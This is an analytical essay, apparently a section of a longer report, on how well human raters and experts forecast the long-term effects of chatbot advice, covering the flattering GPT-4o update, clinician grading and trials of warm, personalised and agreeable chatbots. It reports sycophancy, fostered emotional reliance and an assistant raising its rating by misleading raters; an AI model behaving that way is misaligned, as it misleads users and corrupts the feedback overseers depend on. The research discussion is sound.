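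In a later study of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, forecasters did see all the options. Laypeople's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6, while those of the scientists who had helped design the messages did not correlate with them. Collins reports that these scientists underestimated the average benefit by about a quarter, which conflicts with the large overestimate in Bowen's table. Bowen's figure comes from only 24 forecasters and has a wide margin of error, so it is weak evidence of how far off the experts were.

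Experts have sometimes made more accurate predictions than laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would persuade Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although every group expected larger effects than the researchers found.

A person's record on earlier forecasts was a better guide to how well they would forecast than their title. DellaVigna and Pope used measures such as effort, confidence and accuracy on one forecast to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. On other forecasts, these students beat the academic experts by 15 per cent. An AI developer could choose raters in a similar way, but would first have to observe some outcomes to see who had predicted them.

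### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which experts and user ratings disagreed. OpenAI described it in an account published the following week. Before a release, the company runs automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talk to the new model. It then gives the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares their clicks, preferences and usage with those of people still using the old version.

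The automated tests and A/B test of OpenAI's update looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically reported sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. The company released the update on the strength of the test results, despite the testers' concerns. After withdrawing it, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results were good.

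The testers noticed something that thousands of satisfied users had not reported. That supports asking experts, but it is weaker evidence that they can foresee delayed consequences, because a tester who dislikes a model's tone is describing the response in front of them. In OpenAI's account, nobody predicted that the model would encourage impulsive decisions or that people would come to harm. The testers may have noticed the change because they had talked at length to this model and its predecessors, while users in the trial judged one reply at a time.

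We also don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and that testers complain about 80 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the rest. They would complain about 40 harmful updates and 285 harmless ones, so only about 12 per cent of their complaints would be justified. If they complained about just 5 per cent of harmless updates, that figure would rise to about 46 per cent. One memorable success doesn't show which of these records is closer to the testers' own. OpenAI could find out by logging their predictions before each release and checking them some months later.

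### Clinicians as graders

OpenAI used experts much more heavily that autumn. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company improve replies to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 responses to serious situations and compared a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. They found that the new version gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI.

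Clinicians who graded the same response agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The significance of this depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half of all responses at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each approved 80 per cent at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is not far below the observed range.

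Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Suppose each response either will or won't help the person, and two clinicians agree about 74 per cent of responses. Exactly one of them is wrong about each of the remaining 26 per cent. If they are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy is 74 + 13 = 87 per cent. If they are wrong whenever they agree, it is 13 per cent. The rate of agreement therefore limits how high their average accuracy can be, but sets no useful minimum. The judges of the teaching videos, for example, agreed well with each other but could not identify the good teachers.

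Knowing the subject is enough to find some faults in the response itself. A clinician can recognise that a reply endorses a delusion or ignores a threat of suicide, which an untrained annotator might miss. It is harder to foresee whether a gentle reply will lead someone to call a friend or to keep talking to the chatbot until morning. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that listed clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, along with stockbrokers and court judges, among the professions in which experienced people had performed poorly. The review listed doctors and nurses under both good and poor performance, depending on the task.

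To check the clinicians' foresight, OpenAI would need to know what happened to the people in the conversations. Following up with users in a crisis raises problems of privacy and consent, and randomly giving some of them a reply that clinicians consider worse would be hard to defend. So developers rely most on expert grades in a field where those grades are hardest to test.

### Good medical advice and what people did with it

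Less sensitive medical questions allow a better test. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants said what might be wrong and what they would do, choosing from options that ranged from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and decided which answers were right.

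When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the AI models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who talked to the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

A doctor who graded the models' direct answers would have correctly approved nearly all the diagnoses. But that approval would have been a poor forecast of how real users fared, because people often described their symptoms incompletely and the models based their answers on those descriptions. The researchers also tested simulated patients, played by a language model. These did better than the real participants and were poor predictors of where real people went wrong, which is a reason for caution about any method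 that relies on simulated users to supply the outcome.

The participants weren't ill, so the study measured their decisions, not their recoveries. The models were about two years old when it appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, the study separates knowledge of medicine from knowledge of what people do with medical advice, and doctors' training gives them much more knowledge of medicine.

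Developers could ask doctors to grade whole conversations with real users instead. The doctors would notice when a user left out an important symptom. This would improve the forecast, but it would still be too favourable, because the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of the conversations, and many of those users then gave a different answer.

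## Does asking raters about long-term effects help?

Developers could also ask raters to predict how advice will turn out, which is cheaper than hiring doctors or tax advisers. A rater who scores a tax tip for general quality may not think about how the tip will turn out next spring, but might if the form asked. This could help if raters already know enough to foresee the result but don't use that knowledge.

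### What InstructGPT's raters were told

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reprints part of the instructions that OpenAI gave raters for its final evaluations. Raters had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output, for example, used clear language and answered the question the user meant to ask. A harmless one caused no physical, psychological or social harm and gave no "bad real-world advice".

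These instructions required some foresight, because a rater can't recognise bad real-world advice without imagining somebody following it. If two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters had to consider which was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task. But the instructions didn't specify how far ahead to look. For borderline cases, raters were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, and by that standard the television shopper would have chosen the false answer.

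In the final evaluations, OpenAI had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. Raters could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. When raters labelled the training data, however, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first. The form also had a yes-or-no question about harmful advice, but the reward model learned from the raters' rankings.

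The lack of a time horizon probably mattered less in 2022 than it would for an assistant that people consult about their health or money. Only 3.9 per cent of the prompts in InstructGPT's test set asked for advice. When a user asks for a story about a wise frog, an example from the instructions, a reader's first impression captures most of the story's value.

All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear, but they may still have interpreted words such as "helpful" differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should have. So telling raters what their ratings are for may change the ratings, even if the question stays the same.

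### Rules for the model

AI companies now publish documents that deal more directly with users' long-term interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section discouraging behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users and outside developers cannot override it. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should likewise consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

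Unlike InstructGPT's instructions, which were written for raters, these rules are written for the model. A rater can't tell from a rule against encouraging emotional reliance how to score a warm reply that a lonely user loved. If raters score such replies highly, training will push the model away from the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of this conflict. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI added the reward signal based on users' clicks. Users who clicked thumbs-up were not applying the Model Spec, and most had probably never read it.

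The distinction is less sharp when the rater is an AI model, because developers can give it the same document as a marking guide. The rule against encouraging reliance then becomes a rating instruction too. But the AI rater still has to foresee which replies would make someone reliant, which it can't learn from the rule alone.

### Teaching people to look ahead

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether researchers can change how people form preferences. Using pairs of routes on the delivery-van map, they tried to make some people follow partial return, which ignores what comes after a route, and others follow the regret model, which takes it into account.

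In the first experiment, the researchers calculated these quantities and displayed them beside each route. One group of 39 people saw the partial return, another 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but the first two groups' choices moved significantly towards the model whose numbers they saw. The programs that learned from these choices also drove well more often than those that learned from the control group's, except that with the most data, the partial-return version only matched the control.

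Chatbot developers can't copy this method directly, because the researchers needed to know the value of everything on the map to calculate the regret of a route. Developers who knew the later value of every response would have little need for raters. But the experiment shows that people use information about the future when they have it, even if nobody tells them to.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught participants to calculate partial return or regret instead of showing them the numbers. Participants practised with feedback, then judged 50 pairs of routes without seeing the answers. Each group had ten people, and both kinds of training significantly shifted choices in the intended direction. However, the researchers also changed the wording of the question for the trained groups, so the training may not account for the whole effect.

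A third experiment tested whether the training carried over to a different task. People trained on the van map judged the routes of a spaceship trying to reach Earth, in a world with different rewards. Training in partial return still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new world was too tiring. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than those trained in partial return.

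Finally, the researchers changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's answers slightly towards the partial return model, and the change was statistically significant. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved them slightly towards the regret model, but that change was not significant.

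| What the researchers changed | People per group | Significant shift towards partial return? | Significant shift towards the regret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the calculated quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

The researchers found it easier to make people ignore the future than to make them consider it more. One likely reason is that people were already considering it, so telling them to do so would change little. In the spaceship task, untrained people followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model.

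That supports the view that ratings contain forecasts, but it comes from people who understood the game. In the experiment on wording, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. A better question might have helped the excluded participants most, though someone who doesn't know that hitting a sheep costs 50 dollars needs the rules explained more than a reminder to plan ahead.

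The small groups also make the results uncertain. The statistical tests compared hundreds of choices, but those choices came from only nine or ten people per group, so one or two unusual participants could have strongly affected the results. The null results are also uncertain, because nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from asking about better decisions.

Programs that learned from the regret-trained group's spaceship choices reached near-optimal behaviour more often than those that learned from the control group's, even though training people had not measurably changed how well their choices fitted the regret model. The training may have improved the choices in a way the measure did not capture. But the researchers compared the programs' results by comparing curves, without a statistical test, so the difference may also be due to chance.

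A question can also have an effect its author didn't intend. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the van map that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. They asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with". The question was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck. Instead, the only significant shift was towards the regret model, which doesn't account for luck. The question about better decision-making, which was meant to produce that shift, again had no significant effect. Developers would therefore need to test a new question on raters before relying on it.

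### Advice for the next few months

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people rating realistic advice a question about the long term. These raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, human resources staff, fitness trainers and counsellors. The researchers took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters didn't know who or what had written each response.

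Each rater scored the four responses to a post on qualities such as clarity and warmth, then ranked them by overall effectiveness. The researchers then asked raters to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently "over the next few months" and to rank the responses again by long-term benefit. Raters were supposed to consider whether the advice was feasible and whether the person would stay motivated.

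Both AI models ranked clearly above the Reddit comments on the first question, and their lead grew on the second. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about level overall, and GPT-4o ranked higher on long-term benefit, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (t = 1.78). If the models were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

The change in ranking suggests that raters hadn't fully considered the long term when they first answered. But they may have changed their ranking because being asked to rank the same four responses again implied that their answer should differ. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their design can create such expectations. A stronger test would give each question to a separate group of raters.

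The wording may also have favoured ambitious advice, because it told raters to assume that the person would persist, even though it also told them to consider motivation. A plan to get up at five every morning looks excellent if somebody follows it for months, but most people might give up within a week. As the gym forecasts showed, even behavioural scientists can greatly overestimate how much a programme will change people's habits. It might be better to ask raters what the person will probably be doing in three months, without telling them to assume that the person follows the advice.

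The long-term question didn't favour the less flattering model either. Raters thought that GPT-5 was slightly less concerned with pleasing the user than GPT-4o, but they preferred GPT-4o on almost every other quality and ranked it higher for long-term benefit. They may have been right, since a supportive reply can help someone keep going. They may also have been charmed in the same way as the users who liked the flattering update. (OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT.)

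In a second study, 49 people with similar jobs compared edited versions of the advice. An AI model had edited the GPT-4o replies and the top Reddit comments, either by itself or guided by suggestions from the first group of raters. The question now changed which version came first:

| Place | Most effective overall | Most beneficial in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reddit comment, edited by AI alone | GPT-4o reply, edited by AI alone |
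| 2 | GPT-4o reply, edited by AI alone | GPT-4o reply, edited with raters' suggestions |
| 3 | GPT-4o reply, edited with raters' suggestions | Reddit comment, edited by AI alone |
| 4 | Reddit comment, edited with raters' suggestions | Reddit comment, edited with raters' suggestions |

Length may explain part of the overall ranking. The AI's edits lengthened the Reddit comments from an average of 113 words to 317, and these versions came first. The versions edited with raters' suggestions averaged 120 words and came last. Raters in the PRISM data also gave longer responses higher scores. It would be an improvement if the long-term question made people rely less on length, but the shorter Reddit versions came last on both questions.

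The reversal in first place would matter to a developer, because reward models trained on the two sets of rankings would favour different kinds of advice. But it doesn't show which ranking is better, because Kumar and colleagues measured what raters expected and didn't follow anyone who used the advice. The long-term ranking could be a more careful forecast, or it could reflect a common belief about what helps people, such as the belief that detailed plans work. To find out, researchers would have to give the different responses to people who wanted help and check on them months later.

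### Good for the world

Facebook has tried a question about wider consequences on a much larger product. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes internal experiments, called "P(Bad for the World)", in which the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people.

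The next steps resembled RLHF. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and then showed those posts less prominently. The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce how often people visited or how long they stayed.

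The survey shows that users will give a different kind of judgement if a company asks for one, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give the answers relative to other signals, such as visits. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but according to the team's own summary, it tried a different approach because visits fell. An AI company that asked raters about long-term benefit could face the same choice if the resulting assistant were less popular.

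We can't tell from the fall in visits whether the first version was good for users. People may have come back less often because the feed was duller, or because it no longer provoked them into checking it. The survey also didn't establish that the demoted posts were bad for the world. Users' answers were forecasts about society, and people who disagree about politics could give opposite answers about the same post.

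The question did cover people other than the user, which most chatbot ratings don't. A user might be delighted with a cruel message that a chatbot helped them write, but its recipient doesn't get to rate the chatbot. A rater asked about everyone affected could give the message a low rating, and would need no special knowledge to see that it would hurt the recipient.

### Faults a question can fix

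Asking about long-term effects can help a rater who has the relevant knowledge but overlooks it or gives it too little weight. It can make ratings worse if the rater's beliefs are wrong. Suppose a user asks whether they can deduct the cost of a home office. One reply immediately says yes, while the other first asks whether the user is an employee. As before, the rating is the pleasure now plus w times the expected later value, where w is the weight the rater gives to later effects. The numbers are again invented.

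The quick reply gives 3 points of pleasure and the clarifying question gives 2. An informed rater knows that the tax office usually rejects such claims from employees, and expects a later value of −1 from the quick reply and 1 from the question. An uninformed rater expects 2 from the quick reply, because it offers a saving, and 1 from the question. Telling raters to think about next year raises w from 0.3 to 1.

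| Rater | Reply | Rating at w = 0.3 | Rating at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Quick yes | 2.7 | 2 |
| Informed | Clarifying question | 2.3 | 3 |
| Uninformed | Quick yes | 3.6 | 5 |
| Uninformed | Clarifying question | 2.3 | 3 |

The instruction corrects the informed rater, who now prefers the clarifying question, but it strengthens the uninformed rater's preference for the wrong reply from 1.3 points to 2. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the uninformed rater's chance of picking the wrong reply rises from about 79 to 88 per cent.

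The instruction also increases how much an assistant can raise its rating by misleading the rater. Persuading a rater to expect one more point of later value raises the rating by 0.3 points without the instruction and by a full point with it. Developers who ask raters about the long term therefore need to take more care that raters can check what the assistant tells them.

Developers could choose the weight themselves instead of relying on raters to do it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of preferences that follow different models, because each contains information the other lacks. In their lottery example, preferences based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while preferences based on regret show that buying the ticket was a poor decision. For a chatbot, raters could score how pleasant a reply is and, separately, how much good they expect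 it to do over the next year. Developers could then decide how to weight the two scores.

Asking raters for a third score, for the reply overall, would also allow an estimate of w, the weight they give to later value. The informed rater would give the quick reply 3 for pleasure, −1 for later value and 2.7 overall, which implies that w is (2.7 − 3) / (−1) = 0.3. This assumes that raters can judge each quality separately, which the PRISM data suggest is difficult.

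A more specific question can give raters knowledge that a general request to consider the long term does not, if the person who wrote it has learned from past outcomes, as Gargani and Strong did for teaching. For example, "Does the reply check whether the user is an employee?" would help even a rater who knows nothing about tax.

Observed outcomes would also show whether a new wording had improved the forecasts. Developers could give the same responses to several groups of raters, ask each group a different question, and see whose ratings best matched what happened to the users. They would have to wait for those outcomes only once, because they could use the same results to compare any number of questions.

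## What does a rating of one exchange miss about repeated use?

Suppose a user complains to an assistant about a colleague, and the assistant replies that anyone would be annoyed. A rater who likes this has approved one reply to one complaint. Training on that rating also makes the assistant more likely to sympathise when a user complains every evening for a year, a pattern the rater never judged.

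Over that year, the user may get used to the sympathy and enjoy it less. They may take fewer problems to their friends, or start to find their friends unsympathetic by comparison. Each evening's conversation may also do a little harm that nobody notices until it adds up. The value of a reply therefore depends on how many similar replies come before and after it, which a rater can't see from a single exchange.

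The regret model of preferences leaves this problem out because it assumes that every decision after the behavior being rated will be the best possible one. One sympathetic reply does little harm if the assistant will be blunt when the user needs it, but training an assistant to be sympathetic makes it less likely to be blunt.

### Predicting one's own feelings

To judge repeated use from one exchange, a rater has to predict how people will feel once the novelty wears off. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. People tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long, an error called the impact bias. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main causes. People focus on the event itself and overlook what comes with it, so someone who imagines winning the lottery thinks of freedom but not of relatives asking for money. They also underestimate how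 well they adapt.

The bias affects predictions about both good and bad events, so a rater may overestimate how long a warm reply will please people and how long a curt one will annoy them.

Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues (2009) tested a possible remedy in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. Each of 33 women went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, each woman first predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some based the prediction on the man's photo and profile, and others only on how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Each woman then saw the information she had missed, so all of them began the date knowing the same things. The women who had relied on another woman's report made errors about half as large as those who had relied on the photo and profile.

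The comparison uses only 25 predictions, though a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to being evaluated by a peer, gave the same result. By this logic, a rater who wants to know how using an assistant will feel after a month should ask someone who has used it for a month. But raters may not want that help. Discover's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do* reports that 84 per cent of the women still thought information about the man himself would give them a better forecast of a future date.

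The speed dates tested predictions about the next five minutes, so they didn't measure whether people foresee getting used to something. Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people to foresee this. *Time heals all wounds?* reports that people overestimate their future feelings even after similar events have affected them less than they expected. But Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe earlier health research in which exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced this bias.

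The bias may also be smaller than it once seemed. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* mentions methodological problems in the studies that found it, and *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people predict their feelings about a particular event better than their feelings in general. Raters might therefore predict their feelings more accurately if developers asked how much they would enjoy the twentieth chat rather than how happy the assistant would make them.

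### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured the effects of twenty chats with an AI. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal calculations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal problems or British politics.

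Participants rated the chatbot after every chat. The table compares the warm versions with the reserved ones.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions (points) | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Mood after a chat | 2.5 | Benefit shrank |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Lead grew |

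The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per chat while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19. People adapted to both the warmth and the reserve, as the impact bias would predict. The lead on the first day was about 50% larger than the average over the month. If it had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared at about the 32nd chat, though people may stop adapting before then.

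The researchers measured mood before and after the chats about personal problems. It was 2.53 points higher with the warm versions on average, but their benefit shrank by 0.12 points per session. (Mood also fell by 0.04 points per session with the reserved versions, which is indistinguishable from no change. If both declines were steady, the warm versions' advantage fell from about 3.3 points to 1.8.)

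None of this improved long-term wellbeing. After four weeks, people who had used warm and reserved versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. They also did not differ significantly in loneliness and social connection. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a small average effect over a month, but it could not rule out a larger effect over a year or in people already in crisis.

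After the first chat, people who had discussed personal problems liked the chatbot 3.9 points more than those who had discussed politics, but after four weeks their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one chat suggests that talking about politics did some good, while talking about personal problems did neither good nor harm. However, the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

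A rater who knew the research on adaptation could have predicted that the warmth would lose some of its appeal. The size of that loss would have been harder to predict, as would the lack of any effect on wellbeing, because earlier evidence on chatbots and mental health conflicted. A developer who knows the result could now discount the first-day advantage of a warm reply by about a third, but that correction comes from one model over four weeks and might be wrong for another model.

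Developers can allow for habituation more simply by collecting ratings from people who have already used the assistant for several weeks. The novelty has gone for these people, so they don't need to predict how they will feel without it. Developers could also ask about something other than enjoyment, such as helpfulness. The warm versions never had a significant lead in helpfulness, so first-day ratings of it would not have favoured them.

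### Growing reliance

Ratings from experienced users would not solve every problem, because people can want something more while enjoying it less. In the same trial, people who used the warm versions became less impressed by them but increasingly sad when each week's chats ended. By the end, they also expressed 5.8 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. In the group that had only one chat, warmth made no significant difference to this interest a month later, so a rater judging one exchange could not have noticed the effect in themselves.

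Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a reserved one, one additional person showed this pattern. Among those who also discussed personal problems instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11. Most participants did not show the pattern, and sadness at a goodbye is much less serious than addiction. But an average rating would hide a problem that affects a minority, even if developers collected the ratings after a month.

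Many people worried about dependence on chatbots before this trial, so a well-informed rater could have named the risk but not said how common it was. Without knowing that, the rater would not know how many points to take off a warm reply. The trial gives a rough figure, but a rater still can't tell from one reply whether its reader will be among the few affected.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which early answers were too unfavourable. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire each person had filled in beforehand; for the third, it had no personal information.

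After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, by 0.39 points in the questionnaire group and 0.34 in the memory group. Willingness then rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, where the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day (0.39 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.19). A developer who stopped after one session would have concluded that personalisation makes people less willing to take advice, and would have missed that much of the effect was temporary. Memories can't explain the memory group's initial reluctance, because the chatbot had no stored memories on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise its replies may have caused it.

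Closeness to the chatbot and its perceived usefulness also rose each day in every group, and personalisation made no significant difference to either. We therefore can't assume that ratings always decline with use, as they did for the warm chatbots. Dropout may explain part of the rise, because the analysis covered only people who completed all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot may have left. The trial also had no group that went without AI.

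In this trial, repeated use affected how people related to the chatbot more than personalisation did. An informed rater would probably have predicted this wrongly, because many researchers had assumed that personalisation has a strong effect. Raters can now expect some early reluctance to fade, but the results for the two kinds of personalisation differed enough that those for a third might differ from both.

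Users also failed to notice one of the changes. The researchers counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages, and the number rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. Yet the memory group didn't report more intimate conversations than the others. If the researchers had only asked users how much they had revealed, early or late, they would have missed the difference.

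### What people did with the advice

Reliance does little harm if the advice is good. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults each talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, whose chatbot had also made some suggestions. More than 60 per cent followed advice even when the stakes were high.

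People could predict quite well whether they would follow the advice. Those who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow it were more likely to report having done so. Once the researchers accounted for intention, participants' ratings of how safe or valuable the advice was didn't improve the prediction. This is more encouraging than the forecasts of gym visits, in which scientists greatly overestimated what other people would do. But participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they had earlier said they would.

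Wellbeing was harder to judge from the immediate reaction. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 points on a combined scale, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A rating based on mood would have undervalued the conversations about problems, although a rater who expected lasting benefits from them would also have been wrong. People who followed advice about a problem reported greater improvements in wellbeing, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies, perhaps because people who are ready to make a change tend to feel better anyway.

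In the trial, chatting about gardening did as much for wellbeing as getting advice about a marriage, which few raters would have predicted. This finding doesn't help raters much, because they usually choose between two replies to the same question. The trial compared whole kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show which of two pieces of marriage advice is better. The advice could also have been useful in ways the trial didn't measure. Advice that saves someone a wasted job application is useful even if it doesn't change their answers to a questionnaire about anxiety and mood.

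### When the user's standards change

Raters who predict the effects of repeated use also assume that users' standards will stay the same. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A rater may correctly imagine the conversations a user will have in a year but still judge them by present tastes.

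Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, some of the 1,364 American participants had 12 conversations with an AI, and the rest took part without an AI. The conversations covered personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Some participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to agree with them. Others used a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, or a challenging one.

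In ratings after each session, users of the agreeable version consistently felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on the advice than users of the neutral version. Unlike the warm chatbots, the agreeable AI didn't lose its appeal. Its users felt increasingly understood over the weeks, even though it remembered nothing between sessions.

Outside the sessions, however, people who used the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before. Their lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing people with the AI. Users of the neutral AI felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points for users of the agreeable AI. Once Ibrahim and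 colleagues took the gap into account, the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant. They interpret this to mean that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

The effect on satisfaction was small, and the researchers had listed it as an exploratory measure before the trial. They also chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, where easy agreement is most likely to do harm, so any effect might be smaller in everyday use.

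The DeepMind trial had a similar result. After five days, the group without personalisation and the memory group were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but the questionnaire group was not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it needs to be tested separately.

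A change in standards also makes later ratings hard to interpret. If a user rates the agreeable AI more highly after three weeks, they may have learned its real worth, or they may have come to expect agreement from everyone. A fall in satisfaction with friends is also ambiguous, because someone whose friends never listen might be right to want better ones. In this trial, though, feeling understood by the AI did not measurably increase users' sense of being understood by other people or their willingness to admit being wrong, both of which often accompany feeling understood by a person.

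An experiment with 592 people suggests that the change begins after a single conversation. Those who had used the agreeable AI expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough. But the researchers could see this only by comparing two groups. A rater who has just talked to the agreeable AI can report what they expect of a friend, but not what they would have expected after a different conversation.

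Now that the result is known, developers could tell raters to mark down agreement that the user hasn't earned. Paid annotators might follow that instruction, but users probably wouldn't. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the 33 per cent expected if people had no preference. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that it gave the most useful advice. Better foresight about the advice would therefore not have changed their choice, because their judgement of the advice was not the problem.

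### Harms too small to notice

Satisfaction with other people fell by 0.19 points after 12 conversations. If the fall built up evenly, each conversation contributed about 0.016 points, which is too small a change for anyone to notice after one chat. At that rate, it would take about 63 conversations to move someone's answer by a full point.

Researchers would struggle to detect it too. By the usual statistical standards, the number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference of d standard deviations is

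n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The whole three-week difference was 0.20 standard deviations, which takes about 390 people per group to detect. An effect one-twelfth that size takes about 56,000 per group. It is therefore much easier to find such effects by following fewer people for longer than by asking more people about single exchanges. A rater who already knew that agreement does this harm could take it into account without feeling it, much as a doctor can advise against smoking, although one cigarette does no visible damage, because researchers have followed smokers for years.

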